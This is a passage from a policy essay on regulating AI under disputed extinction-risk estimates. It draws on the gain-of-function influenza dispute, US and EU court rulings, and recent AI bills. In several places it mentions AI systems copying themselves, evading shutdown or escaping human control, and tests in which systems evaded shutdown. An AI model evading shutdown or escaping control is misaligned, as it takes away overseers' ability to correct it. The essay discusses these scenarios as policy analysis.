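| Nobody may develop more advanced AI | 50% | 100 million | 1 in 40 | It can repeal the ban, but not recover the lost years or the patients who died |

At a risk of one in a million, only accident disclosure passes. At 0.38%, every policy passes except the ban, and at 3% the ban passes too. A careful sceptic and a worried expert could therefore agree on four of the five policies even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of eight.

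Some of these policies may be worth having even if the risk of extinction is zero, because AI may well cause smaller disasters. Disclosure would help investigators understand these disasters, and liability would give companies a reason to prevent them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly favours rules for specific uses of AI and ways to redress harm.

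Compensation after the fact is of little use against the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it equally from a disaster that would bankrupt it and from one a thousand times worse. A state could require insurance, but insurers would have to price the risk, and they have no better estimate of it than anyone else.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. The four milder policies would be, since they save more lives the higher the risk is. Making them sufficient is harder. If their effects are additive, together they remove 1.8% of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, that means saving 36 million lives in expectation and leaving nearly 2 billion expected deaths. That person would think a government that adopted only these policies had done something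 useful but had still failed to protect its citizens.

The best defence of starting with mild policies is that they can produce evidence. Accident reports and safety tests might show that the danger is greater than sceptics thought, and the state could then require a licence or impose a ban. The defence works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and the state can act on it quickly.

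### The value of waiting

Suppose the risk of extinction by 2100 is either 0.38% or 3%, and a year of research would reveal which. If the risk is 3%, spread evenly over the period, waiting a year before imposing our measure would lose about 320,000 lives in expectation, because the measure would have removed a tenth of that year's risk. If the government acts now and the risk turns out to be 0.38%, it could waste 7 million lives. A government that takes both possibilities seriously should wait.

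The result changes if the danger is close. Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%. If 10% were the risk of everyone dying, a year's delay would mean the loss of 80 million lives in expectation. This is an upper limit, because the takeover Christiano had in mind might leave people alive. The government therefore needs to know when the danger would arrive as well as how large it is. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project disagreed about the timing by centuries. The government also has to expect the research to succeed, and four months of argument in the tournament gave little reason to expect that.

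Waiting to act is most dangerous when it removes options the state might need later. A state that lets a company publish a model's weights can't withdraw them later, and if an AI system escaped human control, people might never be able to stop it. A ban can also remove options, because a rival country may take the lead and ignore any limits the state later wants to negotiate.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should act when scaling up a technology is irreversible. People learn about its dangers both by using it more and as time passes. Going slowly delays the benefits, but it lets the regulator stop at a safer level if evidence of danger emerges. They prove that a cap on the speed of development, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what companies are learning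 privately. But the regulator in their model starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and regulators who start with very different probabilities could set very different limits. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over which probability to start with.

Delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of losing control below about 1% without falling so far behind schedule that a rival overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the developer used all its computing power for it. The developer has 30 months, so no policy can meet both conditions if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured this productivity, and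 the scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is itself worried about AI.

In Gan's model, systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause, and safety research reduces that danger, so a pause that also stopped safety research would gain much less. A government that chooses to wait should therefore fund this research and say in advance which findings would lead it to act.

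Even clear findings might not produce agreement. If evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic in the 2023 project would put the risk at only 1%, still below the 1.25% at which our measure breaks even. But that 1% would justify a measure that removed as much of the risk at half the cost, which would break even at about 0.6%. Reducing the cost of restrictions may therefore do as much to bring the two sides together as learning more about the risk.

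## How courts and governments have acted on disputed risk estimates

Informed people have disagreed by orders of magnitude about the risks of earlier technology too. In 2014 and 2015, scientists used the same accident records to estimate how often influenza research would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. The US government had to decide whether to keep funding the research. Courts have also ruled on laws against dangers that experts disputed, and their judgments give some idea of how courts might treat a restriction on AI.

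### Two calculations from the same accidents

H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads between people, but about 60% of those with a confirmed infection have died. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an altered virus would infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic.

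Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

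They assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. On these figures, a year's work in one laboratory would kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people in expectation. (They put the smallest death toll at 2 million, probably a slip for 20 million, because their inputs give about 17 million and only 20 million leads to 2,000 expected deaths.) Records from another group of government laboratories, which counted hours of work, implied a risk of 0.05% to 0.6% a year for each full-time worker.

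Lipsitch and Inglesby presented their estimate as an illustration and gave reasons why it might be too high or too low. Most such experiments take place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, so the true accident rate was probably higher, and some countries have laxer standards than the United States. They wanted funding to stop until people with no stake in the outcome had done the calculation properly.

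Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same records but lowered the estimate at every step. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the accident rate at less than one per year for every 70,000 people with access. Ten people have access to his facility. They handle the virus in airtight cabinets and work in pairs when animals are involved. The laboratory vaccinates them, and after any possible exposure it gives them an antiviral drug and quarantines them. The table shows how much each of his changes lowers the estimate.

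| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, per person instead of per laboratory | 14 |
| Allows for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Allows for vaccination | 3 |
| Allows for antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 |
| Assumes that vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Allows for quarantine | 100 |
| Assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |
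| All seven together | 40 million |

Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak far less often than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is about 5 billion years old. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of the two calculations as an example of how widely such estimates differ.

Three round-number factors, 10, 100 and 100, account for five of the seven and a half orders of magnitude between the two sides' estimates. Fouchier admitted that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped, and assumed a factor of at least 10. He had better grounds for the other two, because treatment reduces the amount of virus people shed, and a quarantined worker meets one person or nobody instead of about a hundred.

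Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factors for cabinets and quarantine arbitrary. They cited clinical data suggesting that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many of the workers in the data behind the original 0.2% estimate had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had partly counted those protections twice. The absence of virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years was also limited evidence of a lower rate, because a standard rule of thumb allows the true rate to be as high as 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15%, barely below the 0.2% they had started with.

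Their best objection is that Fouchier's safeguards protect only against accidents in his own laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Airtight cabinets in Rotterdam would not protect a laboratory elsewhere that didn't know what it had received. If the chance of such a mistake starting a pandemic were one in a million a year (an invented number), the total risk would be at least one in a million a year, or about 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate. Any extremely low risk estimate, including a very low p(doom), has to account for every route to disaster.

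Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate may still be wrong. They took their accident rate from infections with other kinds of pathogen, mostly in less well-protected laboratories. Fouchier pointed out that a decade of similar influenza experiments had produced no recorded infections. He also thought a natural pandemic was far more likely than a laboratory one, since natural pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. But this comparison doesn't show that the laboratory risk is worth taking, because the natural risk remains whether or not the experiments go ahead.

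The two sides also disagreed about whether results in ferrets apply to people. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably be milder in people and spread less easily. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this conflicted with his claim that the experiments help to predict human pandemics. If only one altered virus in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the mutations as a warning sign would be responding to harmless viruses three times out of four. An AI company faces a similar objection if it tells investors that its next system will transform the world but tells legislators that the system will be too weak to do much damage.

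The government commissioned a fuller study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the study measured how much riskier it is to work on modified viruses than on natural ones. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, its results implied a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a global pandemic. Because that figure covers the whole country, it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but it is far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. The top of the range is still 50 times the bottom, after eight months of work on a subject with real accident records.

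### What the government did

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Lipsitch and Inglesby published their calculation two months later. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security, and the government asked other researchers to pause voluntarily.

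The immediate reason for the funding pause was a series of accidents at government laboratories, according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The accidents had not caused an outbreak, but they showed that well-run laboratories make mistakes. Officials therefore relied partly on events they had observed. They also asked whether an experiment would create a dangerous virus, which a virologist can judge much more easily than the chance that the virus will escape and spread worldwide.

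The government expected to have a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for deciding whether to fund such projects. People who propose a short pause in AI development, to give researchers time to settle how large the risk is, should expect a similar delay.

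The policy has changed twice more. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a broader set of rules that the White House science office issued in May 2024. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace them within 120 days. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), gave no probability, but warned that unrestricted research could cause "widespread mortality" and blamed the previous administration for lax oversight. It also called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous research in certain countries and a suspension at home. The deadline passed without a new policy, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

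The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment has only the potential for such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. "Potential" means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life sciences research for up to five years.

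Officials can apply the policy without agreeing on the chance of a pandemic, because it concerns what an experiment would produce. Fouchier's estimate of that chance differed from his critics' by a factor of 40 million, but nobody doubted that his experiment was meant to produce a virus that spreads through the air between mammals. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against training a system to copy itself and evade shutdown. Sceptics and worried researchers could both apply that rule, even though they disagree about what such a system would do.

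The policy's vague wording has still drawn criticism. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that the prohibited categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that banning research that helps to detect and treat disease is itself a risk (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter control, says that officials could implement the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Agencies have until January 2027 to write the new terms into their grants and contracts, and the 2025 suspension continues until they finish.

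The influenza case is a limited precedent because the government withheld funding and did not ban the research. A government needs a weaker justification for refusing to fund an experiment than for threatening to imprison people who do it. The 2026 policy leaves privately funded research legal, and the government acknowledges that stopping all of it would require new legislation. Private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI, so a state could not stop that development by withholding grants and would have to coerce the companies.

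### Four judgments on disputed dangers

Courts have had to decide when the state may coerce people on the basis of disputed evidence. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. He wanted to prove that vaccination was useless or dangerous, as some doctors believed. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the legislature knew medical opinion was divided and was entitled to choose between the two views. Judges would intervene only if a law had no "real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invaded people's fundamental rights.

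The deference to legislatures in *Jacobson* is almost the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a legislature heard both sides and capped the size of AI systems, a judge who followed *Jacobson* would not strike the law down just because many experts put the risk at one in a million. The judge would defer equally to a legislature that believed the sceptics and did nothing.

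But deference can lead courts to uphold terrible laws. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* when it allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman whom officials called feeble-minded. The court hardly examined the science behind the law, which was worthless. American courts now examine laws that burden basic rights much more closely. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services during the pandemic. A ban on publishing model weights might receive similar scrutiny if judges regarded the weights as speech, but a limit on chip sales probably would not.

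In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order requiring refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The agency had acted under a statute covering fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Everyone accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but the manufacturers argued that the agency had not shown that lead from car exhausts, rather than from food or paint, was harming anyone.

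A federal appeals court upheld the order five to four. It held that "endanger" means less than actual harm, and that the agency had to consider probability and severity together, so a small risk of a great harm could be enough. This is close to Feinberg's rule for grave harms. The court would not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect where evidence was uncertain because it lay at the frontier of science. The agency could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

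A court would probably be more interested in the evidence behind a p(doom) estimate than in the number itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess. A regulator that cited only a survey median would have a weak case. If it instead cited tests in which systems had evaded shutdown, and explained why it expected worse from more capable systems, it would be arguing from trends and projections, much as the agency did about lead.

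In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The federal workplace safety agency knew of no safe level, so it had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest it thought industry could manage. The court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that the agency first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a "significant risk", and that it had not done so.

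Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. The agency didn't have to calculate the exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

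Those examples are six orders of magnitude apart, but they are still useful for AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. Because extinction would kill everyone, these figures are also roughly the risk to each person alive at the time. The risk would therefore meet this part of the test on either group's estimate, despite the eightfold difference between them. An estimate of one in a million falls between Stevens's examples, and he did not say whether a risk of that size would be significant.

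The agency adopted the 1 part per million limit again in 1987. This time it estimated how many workers would die under the old limit, using records of leukaemia in people who had worked with benzene. No such records exist for AI. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in dissent that Stevens's test would leave workers unprotected when science could not yet measure the danger. His objection would be even stronger in a case about extinction, because there might be no evidence until the harm occurred.

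The fourth case began in 1998, when the European Union banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. Farmers used it to make animals grow faster, and officials feared it would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people. An EU scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug. Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer, sued over the EU ban.

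In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. Under EU law's precautionary principle, the authorities did not have to wait until it was fully apparent that the danger was real and serious. They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality, and it was up to them to decide how much risk the public should bear. But they could not rely on scientifically unverified "mere conjecture" or require a product to carry no risk.

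A court applying the Pfizer test would treat the routes to an AI catastrophe differently. If experiments showed that a model gave amateurs substantial help in making a pathogen, the danger would be no more conjectural than the danger from resistant bacteria was in 1998. Loss of control is a harder case, because researchers can observe bad behaviour in existing systems but have to argue that it would continue, and matter much more, in systems nobody has built. A court might accept the evidence about pathogens and still call a forecast of extinction conjecture.

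### What AI laws ask the state to show

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the best-known American attempt to regulate catastrophic AI risk. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down, and could not have released a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm. Whether a company could release a covered model would therefore have depended on a judgement about probability.

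The California Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He demanded that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", in words quoted by Legal Dive, but didn't say what finding would be enough.

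Newsom's other reasons concerned the bill's compute threshold. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports his complaint that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model and ignored whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement from the California State Senate that Newsom had accused it of going both too far and not far enough. He rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence. But a compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

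The blogger thezvi points out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom accepted much of that a year later when he signed SB 53 in September 2025, after experts he had appointed recommended more openness from AI companies. The law uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, who must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It contains no general ban on releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk.

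SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Forecasters disagree much less about the risk of harm on this scale than about the risk of extinction. In the expert panel's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster and the median expert both thought a disaster of roughly this size more likely than not by 2050. A legislature can therefore justify the law to most sceptics by citing a danger they already expect.

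New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act goes further, imposing extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with especially powerful capabilities. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers must test and secure these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the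 Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but sets no figure for either, so companies have to make the first estimate themselves.

A government can also address particular models instead of setting general thresholds, as the US did in a June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models. Officials then have to justify a judgement about those models but not a rule for the whole industry. However, they have to do this again for every new model that worries them.

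The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would make disputed estimates of that risk much more important. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

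This would reverse the arrangement in *Jacobson* and *Ethyl*, where the legislature or agency chose between experts and judges checked only that the choice was reasonable. A judge would now have to choose, and the government would bear the burden of proof. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose even if the judge accepted Paul Christiano's estimate of nearer 10% than 1% for the next year. But his testimony might be enough if the government had to show only that a serious risk existed.

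The word "imminent" adds to the difficulty. Even the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did not expect AI to displace humans for about two decades, so a judge might reasonably decline to call the danger imminent. A strict standard protects companies from officials who act on a hunch. It works reasonably well for misuse, where the government might show that a model already helps people build weapons, but it works badly for loss of control, because by the time anyone could show that the danger was imminent, it might be too late to block the model.

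The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes the opposite approach. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. A prosecutor would have to prove that a system had a forbidden capability, not that it was likely to hurt anyone, because Congress would already have decided that such systems are too dangerous to build. A critic in *Reason* magazine argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. If so, it would ban many systems that nobody thinks could cause human extinction. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

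| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relies mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Compute and cost, then a judgement of probability |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Compute and revenue; incident reports rely on observed events |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely the same as SB 53 |
| AI Act, European Union | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Capability, which regulators presume from compute |
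| Draft bill from Anthropic | Under revision | Probability and timing, which the government must prove in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced but not passed | Capability |

None of the measures in force requires the state to adopt an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. They mostly require companies to test their models and disclose what they find, which Mill's treatment of poisons would also support. The two proposals that would let the state stop a model outright would require it to resolve the dispute over that probability. Judges would do so under the draft bill, while Congress would do so in advance by passing the ban.

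### Where the older cases differ from AI

In all four judgments, the state wanted to control something that had already hurt people, or something very like it. Smallpox was killing people, lead had poisoned children, benzene had given workers leukaemia, and doctors had seen infections that resisted antibiotics. The experts disagreed about how far to extrapolate, for instance from a high dose of benzene to a low one. AI experts disagree about whether a system capable of causing extinction will ever exist and what it would do. A judge used to the first kind of dispute might treat the second as speculation, however carefully the witnesses had reasoned.

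The earlier disputes also became easier to settle with time. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners put less lead in gasoline, which strongly suggested that the agency had been right about the source. If the agency had been wrong, refiners could have put the lead back. A cap on AI might never produce comparable evidence of whether regulators were right.

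A cap on AI could also impose a larger burden than the measures in these cases. Jacobson risked a $5 fine, and farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, but a cap might delay medicines for millions of people. A court or legislature therefore has more reason to ask for good evidence before approving one. But the harm a cap is meant to prevent is also far greater than any in these cases, and only in *Ethyl* did the court explain how to weigh a very small probability against a very large harm. Even there, the court was interpreting a statute in which Congress had told the agency to act on danger. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic and political importance. An American agency therefore probably could not cap AI development under a general safety law, and Congress would have to decide how much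 risk is too much.
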